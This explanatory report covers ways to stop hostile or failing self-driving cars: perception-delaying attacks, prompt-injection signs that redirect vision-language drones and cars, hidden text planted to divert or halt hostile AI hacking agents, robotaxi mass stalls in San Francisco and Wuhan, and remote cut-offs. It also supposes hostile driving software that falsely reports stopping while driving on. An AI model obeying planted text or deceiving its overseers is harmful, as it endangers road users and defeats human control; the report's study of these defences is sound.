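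To get these results, the attacker had to alter the digital images directly and know the detector's complete design and internal parameters. Ma and colleagues left open whether SlowTrack would work in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up led by the same two researchers, found that it mostly did not. The new attack used a projector to cast patterns onto surfaces in front of the camera. This delayed processing by an average of 2.5 seconds, about nine times SlowTrack's delay in the same physical tests. A car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres in that time. In simulators, the new attack caused a collision or a traffic violation in 97% of runs on average. It still required full knowledge of the object detector, but not of the tracker.

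Later attacks have caused longer delays. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, lists another projector attack, DetStorm, that caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) attacked cars that share sensor data by radio. Their malicious messages pushed processing time beyond 3 seconds per frame, with a 100% success rate on a real vehicle testbed. This attack needs no projector, but it works only on a car that accepts data from other vehicles.

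Slowing a hostile car's computer is a poor way to stop the car, because it makes the car brake late. It could stop the car safely if a separate monitoring program detected the delay and triggered an emergency stop. Many computers have such a monitor, but whoever took over the car might have switched it off. The car might also keep driving despite the delay. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), flooding the network of small, cheap self-driving cars lowered their frame rate but barely changed their steering.

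The delay also fades once the pattern is out of view. A car at 50 km/h passes a 100-metre stretch of projections in about seven seconds, so a defender would have to follow the car with the projector to prolong the delay. Cameras detect projected light more easily at night than in sunshine.

Manufacturers can harden the software by limiting how many objects it remembers. This would limit the delay, but a tracker with a short memory may lose track of a child who has walked behind a parked van. When the SlowTrack team made the detector stricter about what counts as an object, the growth in tracked objects fell by about a quarter, but a stricter detector may miss real objects. Sensor fusion with lidar could also make the car less dependent on the delayed camera data.

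### Signs that a language model obeys

Some experimental robots and driving systems use a vision-language model, an AI that takes in images and text and answers in words. Its general knowledge may help a vehicle handle situations its designers did not foresee. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they receive. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding an instruction in material the model is only supposed to examine, such as a web page or a camera image.

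In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed signs could redirect drones and cars. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download. A search program tried different phrases and colours until it found signs that worked from several viewpoints.

In the tests, one drone had to choose a safe roof to land on, another had to find a particular police car, and a driving program called DriveLM had to choose a car's next action. The team also photographed signs with the camera of a small robot car while a second robot blocked its path. The correct command was to stop, but the sign was meant to make the car drive on. The table gives the share of trials in which the model produced the answer the researchers wanted. The search program had not used the images tested in the first three tasks.

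| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

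The signs affected GPT-4o much more than InternVL2.5. InternVL2.5 often gave the wrong answer even without a sign, so for driving the sign raised its rate of wrong answers by only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it is better at recognising text. In one robot-car test, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as a reason to drive on.

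Holding up a plain instruction often failed. In the landing task, good wording in plain colours worked on GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the search program also chose the colours. The researchers assumed that the attacker could query the same model beforehand and knew its standing instructions from the vehicle's designers. Police facing an unfamiliar car would know neither the model nor its instructions. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a later method that reduces this problem by choosing the text and its position without querying the target.

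Simpler signs have worked less often in later tests. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 5,670 trials of 20 kinds of readable text against models that plan a robot's movements. The text worked 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers had not used a search program to improve the wording, which may explain much of the difference from the CHAI results. Three simple defences cut the success rates by 75% to 100%. In *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a test of 12 models for wearable devices, text in the scene had some of its strongest effects on navigation and safety judgements.

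One of the defences for robots hides text from the model, but a car on a public road has to read signs. Burbano and colleagues point out that self-driving cars already struggle with road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs. They argue that the system should judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task. A car that did this well would still obey a worker's stop sign. It might also obey a police officer's, but a hostile operator could remove that behaviour.

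### Planted text against hostile AI agents

Several teams have used prompt injection to defend against AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task with little human help. Agents have to read the web pages and server replies they encounter, so a defender can plant text there without access to the agent.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system for protecting servers from AI hackers. Mantis runs decoy services with deliberate weaknesses. When an agent breaks into one, the decoy's reply includes instructions that a person looking at the screen would not see. These instructions can lead the agent into an endless maze of fake folders or get it to open the attacker's computer to the defender.

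The team tested three hacking agents, mainly with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without Mantis, the agents broke into the target machines in 60% to 100% of attempts, depending on the agent and machine. With Mantis, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the defence worked as intended in about 95% of runs. Once inside the maze, no agent turned back before the experiment ended.

All three target machines had weaknesses that their makers rated "very easy" to exploit. Pasquini and colleagues argue that this made the test harder for Mantis, since an agent could break in before it tried a decoy. The defender didn't need to know which model the agent used. An attacker who knows about Mantis can tell the agent to avoid its decoys, filter out its standard phrases or have a person supervise the agent, which makes large-scale attacks more expensive. Breaking into the attacker's computer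 raises legal and ethical problems, and achieves little if the attacker has isolated that machine from everything valuable.

Mantis mostly diverts an agent, whereas AutoGuard is meant to stop it. To develop AutoGuard, Lee, Kim and Park (*Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, 2025) searched for text that, when hidden in a web page, would lead a model to treat its task as illegitimate and stop. A 2026 revision of the paper tests AutoGuard on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok-4.3, with 550 harmful requests such as collecting personal data or scanning a website for weaknesses.

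AutoGuard immediately halted 98.1% of the Grok-4.3 agents that used images as well as text, and 82.8% of ordinary GPT-5.2 agents. These figures leave out agents that refused the task before they reached the planted text. The average across all models and set-ups was much lower, at 47.1%. The table compares AutoGuard with three other kinds of text, and shows how many legitimate tasks a GPT-5.2 agent could still complete on the same pages.

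| Planted text | Hostile agents halted, average | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computer-generated string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

A simple command halted almost as many hostile agents as AutoGuard, but it stopped nearly all the legitimate ones too. AutoGuard was more selective but still prevented most legitimate work. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or account settings.

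The operator of a hostile agent can weaken the method with a single standing instruction to ignore such messages. With that instruction in place, AutoGuard halted only 16.4% of agents on average, and the direct command halted 7.7%. AutoGuard still halted 39.5% of agents running on a model whose safety training had been removed, but the legal warning halted almost none.

Even these rates assume that the agent reads the planted text, because the researchers placed it on the second page of every task. They ran each combination once and tested only agents that browse the web. They measured whether an agent halted its current task but did not test whether its operator could start it again.

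Newer models can be much harder to influence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), planted text with fixed wording worked less than 10% of the time on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, even without added defences. A filter reduced that to zero, but an attack that adapted its wording still worked 8.2% of the time. The filter also made the agent less useful to its owner, cutting the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

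*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that even the most robust models remain vulnerable to a group of AI agents that share notes while they search for effective prompt injections. A defender with a copy of the hostile model could run such a search in advance, but police at a roadside might get only one attempt.

Text planted on a road sign can work only if a language model influences the driving, the camera can read the sign and the operator has not trained the model to ignore such text. A conventional driving program that recognises only standard traffic signs would not interpret a written instruction. A sign that stopped a hostile car might also stop other vehicles that use a similar model, such as a robotaxi behind it.

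## When robotaxis lost their connection: San Francisco and Wuhan

Two incidents show what can happen when remote assistance fails for many robotaxis at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's cars stood in junctions waiting for answers from remote staff. In Wuhan, China, in March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped in moving traffic. Neither incident was an attack, but deliberately jamming a robotaxi's data link might have a similar effect.

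### From a lost link to a stopped car

A car and its operator's servers can check their link by exchanging short messages at regular intervals. If none arrives for a set time, the car's software treats the link as lost. That time has to be longer than brief gaps in coverage, such as in a tunnel, or the car would react to every weak signal.

A car that loses its connection still has its sensors, stored map and computer, so it may be able to finish the journey. Its designers may instead have programmed it to park at the next suitable place or brake to a halt in its lane. Cutting the link stops the car within seconds if the software treats the loss as an emergency. But if the software uses the link only to ask for help, the loss may not matter until the car needs help, which could be at the next junction or an hour later.

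A car can also get stuck while its connection is working if remote staff are slow to answer its request for help. A bystander cannot tell whether the request never arrived or is waiting in a queue.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a blackout that hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights on many main roads. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and takes a turn. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

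Sometimes, however, the software sent remote staff a request to confirm that the car should go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. A Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), put the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, or about 36 for each person on duty. That may be enough staff when cars need help rarely and at different times, but in a blackout many cars need the same kind of help within the same hour.

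Suppose each answer takes one minute, so 70 people can handle 70 requests a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 100 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait more than four minutes. Waymo has not published the real figures, but this example shows how a moderate rise in demand can turn a short pause into a traffic jam.

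In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could lengthen such delays further. Smith also noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately.

CBS News cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Others may have gone unreported, and in January a lawyer for Waymo refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret. If 63 is roughly right, there was one such stop for about every 110 dark traffic lights that the cars crossed successfully. A failure rate below 1% still caused serious trouble, because a single stationary car can block an intersection.

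Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, said the stalled cars had hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the burning substation, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). The head of the city's emergency department testified that police had to help move Waymos at four or more intersections. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that one of the department's staff spent nearly an hour on hold with the company. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately. Waymo suspended the service that evening, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. The service resumed the following afternoon.

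### Overloaded staff or a dead network?

In its published explanation, Waymo discussed the backlog but did not mention mobile networks. Outside experts suspected from the start that the blackout had also cut the cars' mobile connection. CBS News later reported that 5G service failed, the cars lost contact with their base, and most of them then pulled over and parked.

The two explanations describe different failures, because a car needs a connection to send a request and join the queue. Both failures could have happened, in different parts of the city or at different times. Waymo's order to pull over suggests that it could still reach at least some of its cars. Smith raised another possibility, that staff sent advice but the cars' safety checks rejected it.

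San Francisco is therefore only a partial test of cutting the link. If the CBS News account is right, most of the disconnected cars parked without help, as well-designed cars should when they lose the link. The cars that caused the trouble had stopped when they needed an answer, and nobody has established how many of them were disconnected.

Experts disagree about the remedy. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure that companies have a backup for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed the rules for requiring a 5G connection and told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without one. Either change would also make jamming less effective, because the link would be harder to break or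 the car would need it less.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests from its cars. It sent its whole fleet a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and firefighters.

ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars stalled again after these changes, contributing to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and that Lurie then asked California for statewide rules on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events. The new stalls show that events other than power cuts can stop many robotaxis at once. They are not evidence that the update failed, because a holiday crowd poses different problems from a blackout.

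### The night the cars stopped in Wuhan

Baidu ran an early pilot project in Wuhan, where hundreds of its Apollo Go robotaxis operated. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, residents began calling the police to report that some of the robotaxis had stopped in the middle of the road. A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 had stopped, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

Some of the cars were on ring roads, which in Wuhan are elevated and have no traffic lights. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane, with traffic passing on both sides. Another passenger, whose car had stopped just after turning a corner, saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, but the door opened normally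 and the passenger walked away.

According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a car carrying a passenger named Lu stopped that evening on an elevated road between fast-moving lorries. The emergency button did not work, and calls through the car's screen kept cutting off. After nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the edge of the road, but Lu was still too afraid to get out until the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived about an hour later.

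The police said that night that a system failure was the likely cause and that nobody was hurt. Later reports also mentioned collisions. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng marking 100 days since the stoppage, describes several rear-end crashes by drivers who could not avoid the stopped cars in time. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of rear-ended robotaxis. These reports are compatible with the police statement, since cars can collide without anyone being hurt.

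### Two explanations for Wuhan

Customer service staff told Lu and at least one other passenger that the network was to blame. Within two days, analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a fault in cloud communication or in the software had triggered a "safe stop". By July, ifeng was reporting as fact that the cars' software had stopped them where they were because they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, the remote computers that support the fleet.

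NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese summary of reports by Nikkei Asia and Reuters, gives a second account. It describes a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had told moving cars to stop on the spot to collect data. If so, the link was working, and the Wuhan cars stopped because of a remote command rather than a lost connection.

Lu's experience fits both accounts. The car could hardly have driven itself to the roadside without working sensors, steering and motor, so it may have been able to pull over from the start. It may have moved because the connection came back or because someone at Baidu sent a new instruction.

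The official investigation has not publicly established the cause. On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish its conclusions, and NOWnews reported that a final report was due by the end of May. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not explained the fault or how it had fixed it. Wuhan is good evidence of what a mass stop does to traffic, but it only weakly supports the claim that a broken link caused the stop.

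### The suspension and the return

Baidu suspended its entire Wuhan service on 1 April. The government then stopped issuing licences for new robotaxis across China and told cities to review the safety of existing services, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add cars, start new trials or expand to other cities, but Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their services running.

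The national review ended in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing licences again. In Wuhan, residents filmed Apollo Go cars back on the streets from early July, some with a safety driver inside. By 3 August customers could book rides in three districts, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

Baidu restarted the service quietly, so most of what is known about the restart comes from users. FintecDaily describes a limited return to suburban roads that avoids the crowded city centre. Customers in one district completed their trips, while those in another could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car. A stalled car would do less harm on a quiet suburban road than on a ring road, but keeping the cars in the suburbs does not show that Baidu has fixed the fault.

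### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

A car needs little more than working brakes to stop in its lane. Pulling over also requires good sensor data and a working computer, because the car has to find a safe place, check the traffic beside it, wait for a gap and steer across. A car that has lost its main computer may therefore have to stop where it is, but one that has lost only its data link can still pull over if the road has somewhere to stop.

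A cautious designer might still prefer an immediate stop, because nobody can remotely monitor a disconnected car and a lost connection can be the first sign of a wider fault. HK01 cites an industry insider who thought the Wuhan cars had probably run a safety self-check and stopped to protect their passengers.

On a fast road, however, the stopped car is a danger. Suppose a driver is following a lorry at 80 km/h, or 22 metres per second, and the lorry changes lanes to reveal a stationary robotaxi. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 33 metres before it starts to slow and another 35 while braking. If the robotaxi is less than 68 metres ahead, the driver has to swerve to avoid hitting it. A robotaxi stopped on the hard shoulder would be out of the driver's lane.

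Smith argues that the difference should affect how engineers classify a car. In the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 system reaches a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. For four years Smith has pressed for the scale to include a minimum standard in its definition of a minimal risk condition, so that not every stop qualifies as one.

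Other drivers can usually get round one stopped robotaxi, but when 100 stop at once, they block several main roads, and the operator has too few people to collect them. TechNode's analysts thought that the designers of the safe stop may not have allowed for a failure on that scale. Ordinary faults tend to affect one car at a time, but cars that share a cloud platform or a mobile network can all lose it at once.

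### China's rule on lost communication

China has since adopted its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026. Regulators approved it on 30 July 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It covers passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking. It requires the driving system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver, and specifies when and how a car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

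The industry ministry had begun work on the standard in 2025, before the Wuhan stoppage. A February 2026 draft already covered level 3 cars whose driver ignores a request to take over. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that such a car could move out of the way of traffic and then stop. Baidu's self-driving subsidiary helped draft the standard, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026).

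The rule most relevant to Wuhan appeared in the draft completed for approval on 16 June. According to ifeng, if a car's communication is unstable or its remote assistance has failed, the car must use its own onboard system to carry out a reasonable control strategy, and may not leave the problem to remote staff. The government has since published the final text. It covers remote assistance, according to a brief TechNode report, but the report does not quote this clause, and the wording may have changed.

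"Reasonable" is open to interpretation. A car that lost its link might comply by finishing its journey or by parking at the next lay-by. The standard's detailed requirements, and how inspectors apply them, will determine whether a sudden stop in the middle lane of a ring road could ever count as reasonable.

Some Chinese cities also regulate the staff who support driverless cars. Shanghai's rules for driverless test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require a minimal risk response and give the company 15 minutes to send staff to a car that cannot move, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Each car must have its own remote safety officer by default, and even with special approval one officer may look after no more than three cars. Even one officer for three cars is about 12 times as many people per car as Waymo had on duty for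 its fleet, although the jobs differ, since Waymo's staff only answer requests. That many officers could handle a surge of questions like San Francisco's much more easily, but they could not help a car they could not reach.

### Cutting the link to a hostile car

Jamming the data link would probably stop some robotaxis, but the police could try to make them stop somewhere safe only by choosing where to start jamming.

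The jammer would also disconnect any other robotaxi within range. If those cars stopped too, they could block the road for police and ambulances heading to the scene, as stalled Waymos reportedly did near the San Francisco substation. Someone might also cut a fleet's connection deliberately to block a city's roads, without taking control of any car.

Cutting the link is most promising against an attacker who depends on it. For example, a criminal who has broken into the operator's computers might be sending harmful instructions to cars whose own software is intact. Cutting the link stops those instructions, and each car then responds to the lost connection as its designers programmed it to. This would not help if the criminal had already sent a destination that the car could reach without the link.

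The method fails against a car whose onboard software is hostile. A car stops after losing contact because it is programmed to, and whoever controls the software can remove that instruction. The car would then drive on through the jamming, like a self-guided drone.

Improvements in ordinary robotaxis will make jamming even less effective. Waymo's update is meant to let its cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests for remote help, and China's standard is meant to make cars handle a lost connection on their own. A robotaxi that pulls over when jammed is safer for people nearby than one that stops in its lane, but one that can finish its journey without a connection will keep going despite the jamming, even if a criminal chose the destination.

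## Stopping a vehicle by remote command or by physical blocking

An operator stops a car remotely over the same data link that a jammer cuts. In July 2026, Waymo stopped one of its robotaxis in San Mateo, California, because the passengers seemed to be firing a gun out of the window. In November, highway police near San Francisco steered patrol cars into another Waymo's path, which kept it from passing them. The police did not contact the company, but the car's collision-avoidance software helped them.

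### Two stops with passengers aboard

Waymo's support staff can watch live video from inside a car in urgent cases. On the afternoon of 6 July, they saw two passengers who appeared drunk passing a black object back and forth. Staff told police they had seen the object recoil like a gun, according to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026).

Waymo immobilised the car remotely in a car park and gave the police its location, according to Los Cerritos Community News (2026). A police spokesperson said the company had disabled it where officers could "set up safely", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Two teenagers were consuming alcohol and shooting water beads at other vehicles*. The two passengers were told that the car was having trouble, a ruse that kept them inside while officers got into position, according to Stumpf's *Don't Get Too Rowdy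 In A Waymo, Kids*.

According to *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026), at least five officers approached with their weapons raised and found two 15-year-old boys, alcohol and a toy that shoots water beads. Nobody was hurt, but the staff's mistake had led to an armed police response.

In the second case, shortly before 4 am on 3 September, Waymo pulled over a car in San Francisco after detecting what it called a violation of its terms of service involving a firearm, and alerted the emergency services. Police detained a boy and a girl and found a real gun, a loaded AR-style rifle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026).

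In both cases the danger came from the passengers, and the car, its software and its operator were working normally. The stops show that a company can use its data link to help the police, but they don't show how a car running hostile software would respond.

### What a remote stop requires

The operator first has to identify the car. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) asks police who call its hotline to give the car's number plate, identification number and location. A street may contain several identical white robotaxis, and stopping the wrong one would waste time and could block the road. Staff may also ask callers to prove who they are, in case someone is impersonating a police officer.

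The car then has to authenticate the command, which means checking that it came from the operator. Usually the sender attaches a digital signature, a number calculated from the message and a secret key. The car can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid one without the key. The command also needs a time stamp or serial number so that the car can reject a genuine stop command that a criminal has recorded and sent again.

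In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of driverless vehicles about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from the self-driving truck company Aurora. In the same set of letters, the shuttle company May Mobility says its system blocks expired and unauthorised commands, and Tesla says its staff must use a physical security device to connect to a car.

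A stop command reaches the car quickly when the network works. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 100 km/h travels 4 to 7 metres in that time, compared with the nearly 100 metres it needs to brake normally. Noticing the problem and confirming which car is involved will usually take much longer than delivering the command.

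In today's robotaxis, it is mostly the driving software that then carries out the command. Aurora's remote staff can only offer advice, which the truck follows only if its software finds a safe way to do so. Interiano says nobody, inside or outside the company, can steer, brake or accelerate the truck remotely. Waymo told Markey that its software can also reject suggestions from remote staff. In San Mateo, Waymo's remote staff therefore probably told the software to pull over and stay parked, though nobody has published the actual command.

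Tesla staff can take over a car that is moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph, but only if the driving system grants them access. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Neither arrangement would stop a fast-moving car if its driving software did not carry out the command.

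A more robust command would act below the driving software, on a separate controller that operates the brakes or motor regardless of the main computer's commands. Stop commands that act at a lower level are harder for hostile software to block, but they leave people less control over where the car ends up, because reaching a safe place takes sensors, a map and steering, all of which the driving software controls.

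### Stolen cars and tractors

Earlier remote stops avoided this problem because a person was steering or the vehicle was parked. General Motors introduced Stolen Vehicle Slowdown on some 2009 models through OnStar, its in-car communications service. Once police had the stolen car in sight and confirmed that conditions were safe, OnStar sent a signal that gradually reduced the engine's power, but the thief could still steer and brake. OnStar first used it in a real chase in October 2009 to stop a stolen Chevrolet Tahoe in Visalia, California.

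OnStar's customers had chosen the service, but ENLETS, a network of European police technology specialists, planned a remote stopping device that would be built into every new car sold in the EU. Police would have been able to stop a car from a control room. The civil liberties group Statewatch published the plans in January 2014. The EU's 2019 update to its main vehicle safety rules did not include such a device.

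In the best-known wartime case, reported by CNN in May 2022, Russian troops took farm equipment worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. They moved some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya but could not start it because someone had locked it remotely. CNN's source said the thieves were looking for people who could bypass the lock and could still sell the machines for parts. Locking a parked combine harvester is far easier than stopping a moving car, because the harvester is already somewhere safe.

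### When part of the system is hostile

Hostile driving software could ignore an authentic stop command and report that the car was stopping while it kept driving, so the operator would need someone at the scene to confirm that it had stopped.

An intruder in the operator's servers could send commands with valid signatures. They could stop cars that should keep moving, as happened by accident in Wuhan, or prevent staff from stopping a dangerous one. Designers can limit the harm by restricting what a remote command can do. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) describes safety functions on the vehicle, such as a speed limit that depends on how close other objects are.

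*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The case casts doubt on what every company told Markey, that its driving software would ignore dangerous advice. An intruder could look for such errors and cause them deliberately.

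The car's radio equipment is another weak point. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) warns that an attacker who takes over the modem controls the car's main connection to the outside world. The attacker could then discard every stop command, which would have much the same effect as jamming. Forging a command would be harder if a part of the car other than the modem checked the command's signature. A malicious software update is worse, because it could replace the program that checks signatures.

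### A cut-off outside the software

Some research vehicles have a cut-off that works without the driving software. *OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a small self-driving vehicle designed for experiments around the public on a university campus. An experimenter holds a trigger throughout each run. Releasing it operates a relay (an electrically controlled switch) that cuts power to the drive motor. The vehicle also has a software emergency stop, which can shut it down more gently but works only while its low-level systems are working.

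The trigger is wired, so the experimenter has to ride in the vehicle or walk nearby. *ZeloS* (2025) describes a research vehicle with a wireless trigger. Its software checks for faults, and each drive module stops if it no longer receives commands from the main computer. Hostile software could defeat that check by continuing to send commands on schedule. A second safety system therefore removes the motors' torque, or turning force, when someone presses a switch on the vehicle or uses a certified wireless emergency stop.

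On a robotaxi, a similar cut-off could work even if the driving software were hostile. If an intruder also controlled the modem or the operator's servers, the cut-off would need its own receiver, and someone other than the operator would have to hold the cryptographic keys. A jammer could still block the signal. Designers could make the car stop whenever the cut-off lost contact, but then anyone with a jammer could stop every such car nearby. A criminal who owned the car could remove the cut-off.

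Removing torque also leaves the car coasting, with the same long stopping distance as a car stalled by a microwave beam. A cut-off could apply the brakes too, as the spring brakes on heavy lorries do when they lose air pressure, but it would still not steer. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes at 4 metres per second squared and runs straight on where the road bends with a radius *R* of 500 metres. It stops after a distance *d* of about 97 metres, by which time it has strayed from its lane by roughly

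*d*² / (2*R*)

or 9 metres, more than two lane widths. A cut-off is much safer on a car that is already standing still or moving slowly.

### Norway's electric buses

If a company can stop a vehicle remotely, so can anyone who gains control of the company or its servers. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the Akershus region, investigated this risk in 2025. It tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. It ran the tests in a disused mine to keep out mobile signals (electrive, *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?*, 2025).

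Yutong had access to the control system for its bus's battery and power supply, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. The company used this access for software updates and diagnostics, connecting over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card. In theory, it could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus did not have this weakness because it could not receive updates this way.

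Ruter found access that someone could misuse, but did not report that anyone had used it to stop a bus. Some news reports overstated this finding. An Associated Press story in Newsday said the test had shown that the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely, and electrive criticised a German outlet for claiming that the manufacturer could stop 850 of them from China.

Yutong says remote control is technically impossible. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says it installs updates only with the operator's approval and that the updates do not affect the vehicle's control systems. This describes how Yutong uses the connection but does not explain Ruter's finding that the connection reached the power supply.

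The bus was easy to isolate because its critical systems had only one connection to the outside. Removing the SIM card cuts that connection, according to Bus-News' *Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses*. Ruter is also introducing a way to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. Ruter expects later buses to be harder to protect because their systems will be more closely connected.

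Pulling out the SIM card protects a bus from a hostile manufacturer, but a criminal could do the same to a stolen robotaxi to keep its rightful operator from stopping it remotely.

### Patrol cars on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers set up a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them, to clear debris from Interstate 280 near San Francisco. A driverless Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and then paused. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo returned to the queue, as Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

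The police said they had not communicated with Waymo about the incident, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. It was unclear whether the car had a passenger. The method did not require a hotline or knowledge of the car's software, but it worked because the car would not drive into the officers.

Five days later, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. The state's motor vehicle department mentioned the encounter on Interstate 280, but *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department's stated reason was that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Three Waymos had driven into one the day before the encounter.

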